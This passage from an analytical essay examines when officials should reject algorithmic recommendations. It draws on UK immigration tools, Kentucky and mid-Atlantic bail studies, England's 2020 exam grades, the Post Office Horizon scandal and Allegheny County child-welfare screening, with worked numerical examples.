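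In November 2024, the ICO accepted the Home Office's account and allowed it to keep the remaining passages secret. The dispute was about access to documents, so the ICO's notice does not establish that officials had effective control over the recommendations or that the tool was lawful.

On 18 August 2025, Privacy International filed a second complaint with the ICO, this time about the use of people's data. It covers IPIC and the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, which recommends whether someone on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag or move to a handheld tracking device. Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025) argues that "design nudges" in both tools encourage officials to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. In 12 weeks of 2023, the Home Office carried out 1,768 reviews of electronic monitoring, and it said it was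 using the review tool in every case at the time.

Officials using the tagging tool appear to have less room to disagree than those using IPIC. According to Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*, the reviewing official can only accept or reject the recommendation, while an automatic "harm score" determines how long the person must be tracked. Privacy International asked the ICO to order the Home Office to stop processing data with both tools, or at least make it comply with the law. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reports that the regulator took up the complaint. Privacy International's page on the case, *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, records no decision.

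The complaint draws heavily on redacted manuals and training guides. These are good evidence of what the software prompted officials to do, but they cannot show how many officials accepted a recommendation they believed was wrong. To measure how a recommendation affects an official's choice, a researcher needs to compare similar cases with and without a recommendation.

### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

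A change in Kentucky law provided such a comparison. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examines about 131,000 decisions by the state's judges on whether arrested people had to pay money bail to leave jail before trial. A court employee scored each defendant from 0 to 24 on a checklist, mostly about criminal history, then described the case to a judge by telephone. The employee could mention whether the score meant low, moderate or high risk. The judge decided within a few minutes.

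In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges not require money bail from defendants at low or moderate risk. It recommended nothing for those at high risk and did not change how the employee calculated the score. Judges could already learn a defendant's risk level, so if a recommendation affects them only by telling them that level, this one should not have changed their decisions.

Before the law, judges released 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. After it, that share rose by 15 percentage points relative to the high-risk group, an increase of about half. But the law also required judges to consider the risk level, so some may have been responding to information they had previously ignored. Albright estimates that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases.

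To separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the risk level, Albright compared defendants on either side of the line between moderate and high risk. Under the law, defendants with 13 points received the recommendation and those with 14 did not. Before the law, defendants just below the line were already 6.5 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail, partly because the judge heard "moderate" instead of "high". After the law, the gap was 12.7 points, an increase of 6.2. After allowing for judges who had not previously used the risk level, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself raised the chance of avoiding money bail by 4.6 to 6.2 points. Since only 16% of defendants just above the line avoided money bail, this is an increase of 30–40% for borderline cases.

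She also looked at people who had a score of zero and were charged only with a misdemeanour, a minor offence. A judge would hardly need a label to see that they were low risk. Even so, the share who avoided money bail rose about 15 percentage points from 66%.

Judges could reject the recommendation by saying a few words to the court employee, such as "flight risk", so the paperwork was negligible and k was close to zero. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made a mistaken release less damaging to the judge. She told McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, that "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". Suppose a judge gives a harmful release four times the weight of a needless detention. The judge would release people with up to a 20% chance of doing harm. If the recommendation halves that weight, the threshold rises to 33%.

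The results fit this explanation but do not prove it. Judges may have complied out of respect for the legislature, or because they learned from the law how much risk the state would accept. The study is much stronger evidence against the idea that judges were merely learning something new about the defendants. Albright also cites David Hausman's finding that release rates at the US immigration enforcement agency fell by 50% after it removed recommendations to release people. But the agency changed its risk predictions at the same time, so his result does not isolate the effect of the recommendations.

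A recommendation can protect a judge from blame, which also complicates the proposal to withhold uncertain ones. Withholding a recommendation to detain frees a judge from blame for rejecting it. But a nervous judge might detain a defendant in a borderline case if a recommendation to release were withheld, because the judge would have no protection if something went wrong.

Kentucky's legislature evidently wanted judges to be more lenient, since it could have preserved the existing rate of release by recommending leniency for scores below 4 instead of below 14. McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge that discouraging officials from rejecting recommendations can improve decisions, by the system designer's standards, if officials weigh the two kinds of mistake differently from the designer. For example, if judges were detaining harmless people to protect themselves, pressure towards release could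 correct that. But judges in Kentucky still refused lenient bail in about half the cases where the law recommended it, so the pressure on them was far from overwhelming.

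## The argument that rejecting an output destabilises the system

The stability argument is that rejecting an output would endanger the whole scheme. A manager might say that exceptions will break the budget, or that nobody will trust the results if officials start changing them. Even an official who is willing to do the paperwork and risk the blame may then accept a wrong output. Unlike a threat of discipline, the argument concerns harm to other people, so a conscientious official may find it especially persuasive.

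The argument usually combines several of these claims:

- An office should treat like cases alike. If a sympathetic official raises one claimant's payment, a neighbour in the same position with a stricter official gets less and never finds out.
- The budget depends on the outputs. A ministry can forecast its spending only if officials pay roughly what the formula produces.
- One person's gain can be another's loss. If a course has 100 places and 100 students, it can admit someone else only by removing a student or overfilling the room.
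- One exception invites others. Each person who obtains one gives more people a reason to ask, and the office then has to explain every refusal.
- A rule may work only because people expect officials to enforce it. If they stop expecting this, they stop following the rule.

Each claim can be a good reason to leave an output alone, depending on four questions. Does one rejection change anyone else's outcome? Does the harm from rejections grow faster than their number? How much harm does leaving the error do? Could a reserve, such as money or places the office has held back, cover the corrections?

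### Equal treatment and precedent

The equal treatment argument is strongest when officials have different reasons for rejecting outputs. Inconsistency between officials was part of the Australian government's case for its aged care algorithm. A claimant can fairly complain that a neighbour receives a higher payment, even though it does not reduce their own.

A wrong output, however, already treats like cases differently. If software misreads a woman's payslip and underpays her, she receives less than other people with the same income until the payment is corrected. The case is harder when an error affects many people and only some of them complain. Suppose the software undercounts the rent of 400 claimants and 50 of them object. Correcting only those 50 payments leaves the other 350 claimants worse off than those who objected. But refusing all 50 would leave all 400 worse off than everyone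 whose rent the software counted properly, so equal treatment is a reason to find the other 350.

The fear of precedent can be put in numbers. Suppose each correction prompts, on average, r further requests that the office grants. One correction then leads to a total of

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

as long as r is below 1. If r is 0.5, the office ends up making two corrections, and if r is 0.9, it makes ten. If r stays at 1 or above, the number keeps growing until nobody is left to ask. The harm from one exception can therefore be many times larger than it first appears.

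If officials change only wrong outputs, the number of changes cannot exceed the number of errors, but if they make exceptions for anyone with a sympathetic story, it could reach the entire caseload. Fear of setting a precedent is therefore a much better reason to oppose leniency without criteria than to oppose correcting errors. People with correct outputs will also ask for changes, and refusing them takes time. If 2,000 people apply and each request takes an hour, one official will need more than a year to answer them, even if only 400 requests are valid.

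### When the number of places is fixed

One person's gain can literally be another's loss. *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (Gale and Shapley, 1962) studies colleges that can each admit only a fixed quota of applicants. It defines a set of admissions as stable if no applicant and college would both prefer each other to what they have now.

Gale and Shapley also gave a procedure that always produces a stable result. Every applicant applies to their first choice. Each college provisionally keeps the best applicants it has room for and turns away the rest, who apply to their next choice. Colleges then compare the new applicants with those they kept, and may turn away someone they had kept earlier. This continues until every applicant either has a provisional place or has no colleges left to apply to.

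Suppose three schools, North, South and West, have one place each and rank pupils by the same test score. Three pupils, including Cleo, all prefer North to South and South to West. A clerk has entered Cleo's score as 70 instead of 95.

| Pupil | Recorded score | School | Correct score | School after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | North | 90 | South |
| Ben | 80 | South | 80 | West |
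| Cleo | 70 | West | 95 | North |

With the correct scores, all three pupils apply to North, which keeps Cleo. Ana and Ben then apply to South, which keeps Ana, and Ben goes to West. Correcting one score has changed all three pupils' schools. An admissions officer would be right to warn that helping Cleo will displace other children, and the harm is larger than one would expect from a single correction.

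But the uncorrected allocation is the unstable one in Gale and Shapley's sense, because Cleo would rather be at North, and North, if it knew Cleo's real score, would rather have her than Ana.

A single spare place would prevent the displacement. If North could take a second pupil, Cleo would move there, Ana and Ben would stay where they were, and West would have a vacancy. The harm also depends on timing. If the clerk finds the mistake before the schools send their letters, the office can rerun the procedure and nobody loses a place they were counting on. After the letters go out, Ana's family may have moved house to be near North. An office that commits to outputs early creates much of the harm that it can later cite as a reason not to correct them.

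### When the budget depends on the outputs

Suppose a scheme spends $200 million a year on 10,000 cases, an average of $20,000 each, and 4% of its outputs are too low by $5,000. Correcting all 400 errors costs $2 million, or 1% of the budget. More generally,

cost as a share of the budget = error rate × average correction ÷ average payment

which here is 4% × $5,000 ÷ $20,000 = 1%. This cost grows in proportion to the number of corrections and no faster. Refusing to correct the errors doesn't make the $2 million disappear, because the 400 claimants then bear it at $5,000 each.

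If 40% of the outputs are too low, correcting them costs $20 million, or 10% of the budget, and many offices could not find that much mid-year. The outputs themselves cause this instability, even though the stability argument may seem strongest in this case. The ministry has promised payments that its budget cannot cover, and a ban on rejections means that 4,000 claimants are underpaid to cover the shortfall.

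A finance ministry could reasonably object that corrections tend to raise payments, because people seldom complain about receiving too much. If 200 outputs are $5,000 too low and 200 are $5,000 too high, correcting all of them costs nothing overall, but correcting only the low ones costs $1 million. Officials may also raise payments that were already right, so the cost depends on how accurate their rejections are. An office could check a random sample of all its cases to find overpayments as well as underpayments, although recovering money from people who have already spent it causes hardship.

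A reserve can cover the cost of errors if their number is predictable. If each of the 10,000 outputs has an independent 4% chance of being $5,000 too low, the number of errors will be between about 360 and 440 in 95% of years. A reserve of $2.2 million would nearly always be enough.

Binding every official to one system makes errors less predictable, because they occur together. A formula might be right in most years but have a one-in-ten chance each year of receiving a faulty update that underpays 4,000 people. It would still average 400 errors a year, but the office would need no reserve in a good year and $20 million in a bad one. Robodebt was a real example of a shared error, since the same averaging method produced unlawful debts across Australia.

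Officials who decide separately also make some of the same mistakes, because they have the same training and may share the same prejudices. A shared software fault has the advantage that a programmer can fix it for everybody at once, but someone has to discover it first. An office that forbids officials to reject outputs loses an early sign of trouble, such as officials in several towns rejecting the same kind of output in the same week.

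### When a rule depends on people's expectations

Economists have a well-developed version of the claim about expectations. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrate it with houses on a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody build there, so it announces that it will not pay for flood defences. But once people have built houses, protecting them becomes the best course. People foresee this and build anyway. This problem, called time inconsistency, arises when the best plan to announce in advance is no longer the best choice when the time comes to carry it out. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* explains that limiting policymakers' discretion can therefore sometimes produce better results, even by the policymakers' own standards.

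A benefits office could face the same problem. Suppose 1,000 claimants must report their income each month. Reporting on time costs a claimant $20 in time and effort, while a late report costs the office $50 in extra work. The office announces a $100 penalty for late reports. If claimants believe it, perhaps 990 report on time and ten are late because of illness or bad luck. The total cost is $20,300, excluding the penalties, which only move money from claimants to the office.

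Once a report is late, though, the penalty cannot change that. An official who waives it out of kindness seems to harm nobody, but if claimants come to expect waivers, all 1,000 may report late, at a total cost of $50,000. Most of the harm occurs when claimants' expectations change, rather than building up steadily with each waiver. A reserve would help little, because it would only make the waivers easier to afford.

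This is a serious argument against waiving penalties freely, but it does not apply to correcting a mistake. A claimant's incentive to be punctual is

penalty × (chance of a penalty if late − chance of a penalty if on time)

Suppose the penalty for reporting late is $100, and a claimant would accept $20 of trouble to report on time. If the software keeps perfect records and officials waive no penalties, reporting on time saves the claimant $100. If the software records 30% of punctual reports as late and officials may not change the result, reporting on time saves only $70 on average, because punctual claimants are still penalised 30% of the time. If the software got more than 80% of punctual reports wrong, reporting on time would not be worth the trouble. An official who cancels a penalty for a claimant who did report on time therefore strengthens the incentive to do so.

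Some exceptions are also compatible with a firm rule. An office can announce in advance that it will excuse anyone who was in hospital, and honouring that promise does not encourage healthy people to report late. This depends on officials being able to recognise false excuses. If they accept half of them, the incentive to report on time drops to $50 for a claimant willing to invent an excuse.

### How a warning may affect an official

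The way a manager describes a risk can affect an official's decision even when the facts stay the same. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. Of those who read this version, 72% chose the certain option. Other participants read that 400 people would die under the first programme, which is the same result, and only 22% chose it.

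A stability warning describes rejecting an output as a loss to the scheme, but the manager could just as accurately describe accepting it as a loss of $5,000 to a claimant who is entitled to the money. An official who hears only about the scheme may give the claimant's loss too little weight. However, participants in the experiment who read about deaths were more willing to gamble, so a warning about losses will not necessarily make an official cautious. Its effect may depend on whether the official sees accepting the output as the safe choice.

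Officials may well think that rejecting an output destabilises the system if the output has already taken effect. William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser's *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988) found that people making hypothetical choices, such as how to invest an inheritance, were more likely to choose an option when it was described as the existing arrangement. Once a payment has been stopped, the stoppage is the existing arrangement for the official who reviews it, whereas an official who reviews the proposal beforehand would have to make a change to stop the payment. Preferring the existing arrangement isn't always a bias, since changing it can have real drawbacks.

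A vague warning can also outweigh almost any individual case. Suppose an official is 90% sure that an output underpays someone by $5,000, so a correction has an expected benefit of $4,500. If the official also believes there is about a 1 in 44,000 chance that rejecting the output would destroy the $200 million scheme, the expected loss cancels that benefit. No official can estimate such a small probability from a single file. A manager who wants officials to consider the scheme's stability should tell them what a correction is likely to cost. Officials who are told "about $5,000 from a reserve of $2.2 million" would make very different decisions from those who are told "it could bring down the scheme".

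These are predictions from research on other kinds of choices. The experiments with Dutch civil servants and with European recruiters and bankers don't test them, because the researchers varied the source of the advice or the type of AI, not what participants believed a rejection would do to a wider scheme. A direct test would give three groups of officials the same cases and recommendations. One group would also get a general warning about stability, another would get an accurate figure for the disruption a rejection would cause, and the third would get neither. Comparing the groups would separate the effect of alarm from the effect of information.

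### England's exam grades in 2020

In March 2020, the British government cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of the pandemic. The exams included A levels, which students usually take at 18 and universities use to decide whom to admit. In *Letter from Secretary of State for Education to Sally Collier*, Williamson (2020) directed the exams regulator, Ofqual, to arrange calculated grades based on schools' judgements. Ofqual was, "as far as is possible", to maintain standards and keep the distribution of grades similar to that of previous years. Appeals were to focus on whether the process had used the right data and followed its own rules.

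Teachers submitted the grade they thought each student would have achieved and ranked the students in each subject. A statistical model then predicted each school's distribution of grades from its past results and its current students' earlier attainment. The ranking helped determine which students moved up or down. If a school had never produced a top grade in physics, the model might not predict one that year either, however good the school's best physics student was.

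The case for adjusting teachers' grades was strong. According to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), using them unchanged would have raised the share of A* grades, the highest available, from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had generally predicted how students would do on a good day. Some schools were also more optimistic than others, so a student with a cautious teacher could have lost a university place to an equally able student with a generous one. Ofqual said the key purpose of the adjustment was to prevent this kind of unfairness. It also argued that inflated results would have undermined confidence in the grades.

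However, the model treated students in small classes differently, giving more weight to teachers' grades where a school's past results were an unreliable guide. Figures in Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) show that this benefited students at independent, fee-paying schools. About 8% of A-level entries from these schools were in small classes, compared with 0.6% of those from sixth-form colleges, which are mostly large state institutions. The share of grades at A or above rose by 5.4 percentage points from 2019 at independent schools but by only 0.2 at sixth-form colleges.

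Students received their A-level results on 13 August. The model had lowered the teacher's grade for 39.1% of entries and raised it for 2.2%. Of the 274,566 students who took at least one A level, 177,196 had one or more grades lowered and none raised. Some of the lowered grades may have been right, since teachers had been optimistic. When Ofqual tested its approach on data from 2019, the approach predicted more than 90% of students' grades to within one grade in 51 of 55 subjects. Ofqual considered this broadly comparable to the consistency of ordinary marking, but a student can lose a university place by missing a single grade.

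Ofqual had expected to correct the worst anomalies on appeal. Taylor later explained in *Written statement from Chair of Ofqual to the Education Select Committee* that problems such as the treatment of bright students at historically low-attaining schools affected about 0.2% of grades. Ofqual could not tell in advance which of these grades to change. A student with a wrong grade would therefore have to keep it until an appeal succeeded, while universities were already filling their courses.

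FE Week reports that Williamson twice insisted in the week of the results that there would be "no U-turn". On 17 August, Taylor (2020) announced a reversal in *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual*, giving students the higher of their teacher's grade and the calculated grade. Taylor wrote that Ofqual had always aimed to protect public trust in qualifications, but accepted that its approach had damaged public confidence. The next day, in *Gavin Williamson – 2020 Statement on GCSE and A-Level Results*, Williamson (2020) acknowledged more "inconsistency and unfairness than can be reasonably resolved through an appeals process".

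The withdrawal displaced people, or at least threatened to. According to Times Higher Education's *A levels*, many universities had already admitted students who had narrowly missed their grades. By 18 August, more than 80,000 students had accepted somewhere other than their first choice or were still deciding. Medicine was the hardest case, because the government limits student numbers and hospitals can supervise only a limited number of students. Times Higher Education's *Government agrees to fund extra medical places in England* reports that medical courses had already filled up when the first results came out, so many applicants who now had the required grades would have missed out.

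The government responded by lifting the cap on medical places and agreeing with universities that they would honour offers wherever possible, or else provide another course or a place the following year. The University of Sheffield's *Clinical courses* describes a policy for choosing which students would have to wait until 2021, because the university still had limited room for face-to-face teaching and limited clinical placements. The correction therefore delayed some students by a year, which is a real harm but a smaller one than losing the place altogether.

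Ofqual's warning about national standards also proved partly right. The final share of A-level grades at A or above in 2020 was 12.9 percentage points higher than in 2019. Schools Week (2023) reports that the share rose from 25.2% in 2019 to a peak of 44.3% in 2021, then fell to 35.9% in 2022 and 26.5% in 2023. The peak followed a second year of cancelled exams, so the withdrawal was not its only cause. Ofqual's *Guide to AS and A level results for England, summer 2023* (2023) describes 2023 as a return to pre-pandemic grading. Abandoning the calculated grades contributed to several years of results that were hard to compare with earlier ones, but it did not permanently destroy the standard.

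The withdrawal raised the share of grades at A or above by a further 11.7 points at independent schools, compared with 9.5 points at sixth-form colleges. This supports Taylor's claim that the adjusted grades, despite their faults, gave private schools less of an advantage than teachers' grades did.

Taylor did not think a better algorithm would have made the results much more acceptable, because students were unwilling to accept a lower grade without the chance to sit the exam. If he is right, consistency with previous years was not enough to preserve public confidence, and a government that defends an output as necessary for public confidence needs to ask whether the people subject to it trust it.

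### The Post Office and the "appalling vista"

In 1999 Britain's state-owned Post Office began introducing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Self-employed subpostmasters ran many Post Office branches and were contractually responsible for shortfalls. Errors in Horizon made money appear to be missing, and some subpostmasters went to prison. Rowe reports in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* that more than 700 branch managers were convicted between 1999 and 2015 and that around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted.

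In August 2010, Rod Ismay, a senior manager at the Post Office, wrote an internal report defending Horizon against its critics. He warned that the Post Office would have to disclose any independent review in court, and that if it appeared to doubt its own system, "all criminal prosecutions would have to be stayed", or halted. He added that a review would raise questions for the Court of Appeal about people already convicted and imprisoned. Ismay later told the public inquiry that he had been asked to set out the reasons for confidence in Horizon.

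Ismay's prediction about the consequences was reasonable. The prosecutions relied on the same system, so a serious fault in Horizon could cast doubt on many convictions at once. This is an extreme form of the fear of precedent, and it came true. But the number of cases a review might reopen was a reason to hold one, because any of those convictions might have been wrongful.

The Post Office commissioned outside investigators in 2012. In July 2013, one of its lawyers, Simon Clarke, advised that a Fujitsu engineer who had given evidence for the prosecution had failed to disclose faults he knew about. The Post Office began reviewing past cases, but the convicted subpostmasters did not learn of Clarke's advice until 2020. Meanwhile, it continued to defend Horizon in public and in court. In December 2019, in a case brought by 555 claimants, the High Court found that faults in Horizon had caused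 false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more in 2024.

These records establish that a manager saw and said that showing doubt could endanger past convictions, but not how much this fear delayed the correction compared with a sincere belief in the software, poor legal advice or the wish to recover money. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry has published a first volume on the human impact and redress, but according to Rowe its chair, Sir Wyn Williams, had yet to publish his final report. Police were investigating 15 suspects and had not yet decided whether to bring charges.

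The cost of leaving the errors in place is clearer. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* reports that approximately £1,731 million in Horizon compensation had been paid to more than 14,000 claimants by 30 September 2026. That is an average of at most about £124,000 each, and the total excludes the cost of the court cases, the Inquiry and the police investigation. Anyone who argued in 2010 that a review would be too disruptive needed to weigh the disruption against the growing cost of leaving the errors uncorrected.

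Lord Denning, a senior English judge, had openly made a similar argument 30 years before. Six men serving life sentences for the Birmingham pub bombings of 1974, which killed 21 people, said the police had beaten them in custody and tried to sue. In 1980, Denning ruled in the Court of Appeal that their case should go no further. If the men lost, he reasoned, many people would have spent time and money for nothing. If they won, it would mean the police had lied and used violence, the court had wrongly admitted the confessions, and the convictions were mistaken. He called this "such an appalling vista" that every sensible person would want the case to stop.

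Denning also had a legitimate concern about finality. The trial judge had already heard the allegations of violence and admitted the confessions. Courts could never finish their work if people could reopen every decision in a new lawsuit. The House of Lords upheld the result in 1981 on the ground that the men were misusing a civil case to attack a criminal conviction. That reason would apply equally to a trivial complaint and a grave one. Denning's appeal to the "appalling vista" goes further, because it makes more serious errors harder to correct.

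The Court of Appeal quashed the men's convictions in 1991, after they had spent 16 years in prison. Lawyers and journalists could challenge Denning's reasoning because he had published it, whereas the subpostmasters had never seen the internal report they needed to challenge. Many of them believed for years that they were the only ones with a shortfall. England's A-level students all received their results on the same morning and compared them with what their teachers had predicted, and the calculated grades were withdrawn within four days.

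## Whether officials' rejections make decisions better or worse

The people who doubted Horizon and England's calculated grades had good reason to. But such cases become famous because the system failed, so they are a poor guide to what usually happens when officials reject an output. If officials mostly reject correct outputs, requiring them to follow the system would reduce mistakes, and decades of research suggest that it often would.

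### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of using information about a person: expert judgement (clinical prediction) and a fixed formula (statistical prediction). Meehl found about 20 studies, and in nearly all of them the formula did at least as well as the expert. In 2006 Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues reviewed 56 years of such research and found that formulas were somewhat more accurate on average.

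Meehl also described a case in which the expert should ignore the formula. Suppose a formula uses a professor's habits to predict a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should predict that he will stay at home. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, but anyone can verify one, and it makes the trip very unlikely. Experts may treat every unusual detail as if it were as decisive as a broken leg, and Meehl thought they should overrule a formula very seldom.

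How strong the evidence must be depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose an official must choose between two options, such as stopping or continuing a payment, and both mistakes are equally bad. By Bayes' rule, after the official notices some warning sign,

odds that the output is wrong = (wrong outputs ÷ correct outputs) × (frequency of the sign among wrong outputs ÷ its frequency among correct ones)

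Rejecting the output reduces errors only if these odds are above 1. If the system is wrong in 10% of cases, the sign must be more than nine times as common among wrong outputs as among correct ones. If it is wrong in 40% of cases, the sign need only be more than 1.5 times as common. When a system is wrong more than half the time, officials can reduce errors even by rejecting outputs at random. About 85% of the fraud findings that Michigan's computer made on its own were wrong, so an official who rejected half of them at random would have cut the errors from 85 in every 100 to about 50.

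### The argument from noise

Officials also disagree with each other. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein's 2021 book *Noise* uses that word for unwanted variation in judgements that ought to be the same. Suppose a claimant needs $100 of help a week. Half the officials would award $80 and the other half $120, so they are right on average but wrong every time. A formula awards $110, whoever handles the case. A standard measure of error is

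mean squared error = bias² + noise²

where bias is the average error and noise is the standard deviation of the judgements. The officials score 0² + 20² = 400 and the formula scores 10² + 0² = 100. A formula with a consistent fault can therefore be more accurate than officials who have no fault on average, and letting officials reject its figure brings some of the noise back. This is a reason to bind officials in addition to equal treatment. But it depends on the size of the fault, since a formula that always awarded $70 would score 900.

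### Sixty-two bail judges

The most detailed test of officials' rejections is *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), which covers 37,855 bail cases in a large mid-Atlantic American city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm used facts such as age and criminal record to score each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and on the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detaining anyone who scored 6 for risk of a new arrest, about 16% of defendants. The 62 judges could reject a recommendation for any reason. They released 54% of the defendants the algorithm recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

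A judge might reject recommendations only because the judge is more lenient than the algorithm's designers, so rejections alone don't show how well the judge predicts misconduct. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they measured what share of those released missed court or were arrested again, then estimated what that share would have been if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest scores.

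The estimate is difficult because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judges kept in jail, and nobody can observe what those people would have done had they been released. Any attempt to check officials' rejections against results has this problem, because only some choices have observable outcomes.

Angelova and colleagues got around the problem by using the court's rota, which assigned cases to judges more or less at random within each shift, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. Suppose that, among defendants below a certain score, the misconduct rate is 16% for judges who release 80% of them and 15.5% for judges who release 90%. Extending this trend suggests that the rate would be 15% if all of them were released. By repeating this for a range of scores, they could estimate how the algorithm would have performed at each judge's release rate.

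On this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release. The version Angelova and colleagues published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 gives the same 90% and 10% shares.

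The comparison with random choice is the least certain of these results. Its standard error is 14 percentage points, compared with six for the 90% estimate. All the results depend on extending the line to defendants whom no judge released. With no assumption about how detained defendants would have behaved, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. But when the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about everyone else, the share was still at least 87%.

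Angelova and colleagues also point out that the city could have lowered the misconduct rate from 15.9% to 14.7% by releasing every defendant. However, the total number of defendants who committed misconduct would have risen. The judges released 83 of every 100 defendants, and about 13 of those 83 missed court or were arrested again. If the city had released all 100, about 15 would have done so.

The judges had little chance of finding a decisive fact that the algorithm had not considered. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing. The hearing lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant no questions. The study is therefore strong evidence about officials who review files quickly, as many do, but weaker evidence about those who have time to investigate.

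### What the better judges did differently

The better judges rejected recommendations about as often as the others, and they used the algorithm's inputs in nearly the same way. Years of experience, political affiliation and a law degree made no detectable difference. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges.

The two groups differed mainly in how they used information the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges were less willing than the better ones to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more willing to release people whose reports contained warnings that did predict it. In a survey of 28 judges, the better ones reported giving more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, and less to race.

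Recent cases also affected the weaker judges more. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial on another charge, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts. The same judge could therefore release or jail the same defendant depending on the day of the hearing. The better judges' release rate did not change detectably. Across all the judges, the misconduct rate among released defendants hardly moved, so the extra caution did not make their decisions more accurate.

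The better judges may have done better partly because of the conditions they set for release, not only their predictions. They were more likely to require drug treatment or supervision and less likely to demand money bail, and treatment may have prevented some missed court dates. The "better" group consisted of every judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so some of them may also have done worse than the algorithm.

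Differences in judges' skill persisted. A judge whose results were one point worse than the algorithm's in the first half of their cases was, on average, about 0.7 points worse in the second half. An office could in principle give more freedom to officials with good records, but even with hundreds of cases per judge, the estimates were generally too imprecise to identify the skilled judges reliably.

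### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Officials who have useful information can catch errors that a system misses. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave its child-welfare hotline workers a risk score from 1 to 20 to help them decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Because of a software fault, the system read parts of some families' histories as zero. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the scores to compare those workers saw with those they should have seen. The data cover 11,802 reports from 2015 to 2017, before and after the county introduced the tool.

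The highest-risk reports carried a "mandatory" label, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close one without an investigation. Workers investigated 66% of all reports with this label but only 57% of those that had it by mistake. They did better with scores that were too low. Among reports shown with a score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Investigators then accepted more than half of the families in the first group for services, compared with 15% in the second, which suggests that the workers had found families who needed help.

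The workers were worse at catching false alarms. Except among the highest scores, they were not clearly less likely to investigate when the score was too high. Even when a report mistakenly had the mandatory label, they investigated more than half the time, although what the caller told them may have justified some of those investigations.

The workers had information that the faulty calculation lacked. They had heard the caller's account, which the model did not use, and they could open the county's records, which still showed the correct history. They had learned to read those records before the score existed. A past removal of a child that the software had counted as zero is much like a broken leg, because it mattered a good deal and a worker could look it up.

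The Allegheny result is compatible with the one from the bail courts, since people may be good at spotting a missing record but bad at predicting the future. De-Arteaga and colleagues measured whether workers moved towards the score that the model would have produced with correct data, while the bail study measured whether judges could improve on a model that was working as intended.

Agencies may also lose the ability to spot such errors. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had screened calls before the tool arrived. Closer agreement might improve decisions when the scores are right, but it would leave an agency exposed to a fault like Allegheny's once the senior workers had retired.

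### Racial disparities with and without the workers

Rejections can also change who bears the burden of a system's decisions. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) interviewed Allegheny workers and compared four years of their decisions with what would have happened if the algorithm had decided alone. The gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated would have been 20% under the algorithm alone, but was 9% under the workers. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022) repeated the calculations with updated data the county later supplied and found the same main result.

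A smaller gap does not by itself show good judgement, because random decisions can also shrink it. If an algorithm recommended investigating 70% of Black children and 50% of white children, and workers decided half of all cases by coin toss instead, they would investigate 60% and 50%, which halves the gap. The interviews are the best evidence that the workers did more than override the algorithm at random. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post about the research, describes a worker who checked a family's criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused drugs. The worker said that a prison term ten years earlier had "nothing to do with what's going on today". Such records can raise a family's score long after they stop being relevant.

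Algorithms can also correct workers. *Better Together* (2025) reports a field experiment in child protection in which giving workers access to a risk score reduced the disproportionate investigation of low-risk Black children. It suggests that the score may have given workers a better benchmark than a stereotype. If both findings hold more widely, an agency could have smaller disparities by using workers and a score together than by using either alone.

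### Aims that a prediction leaves out

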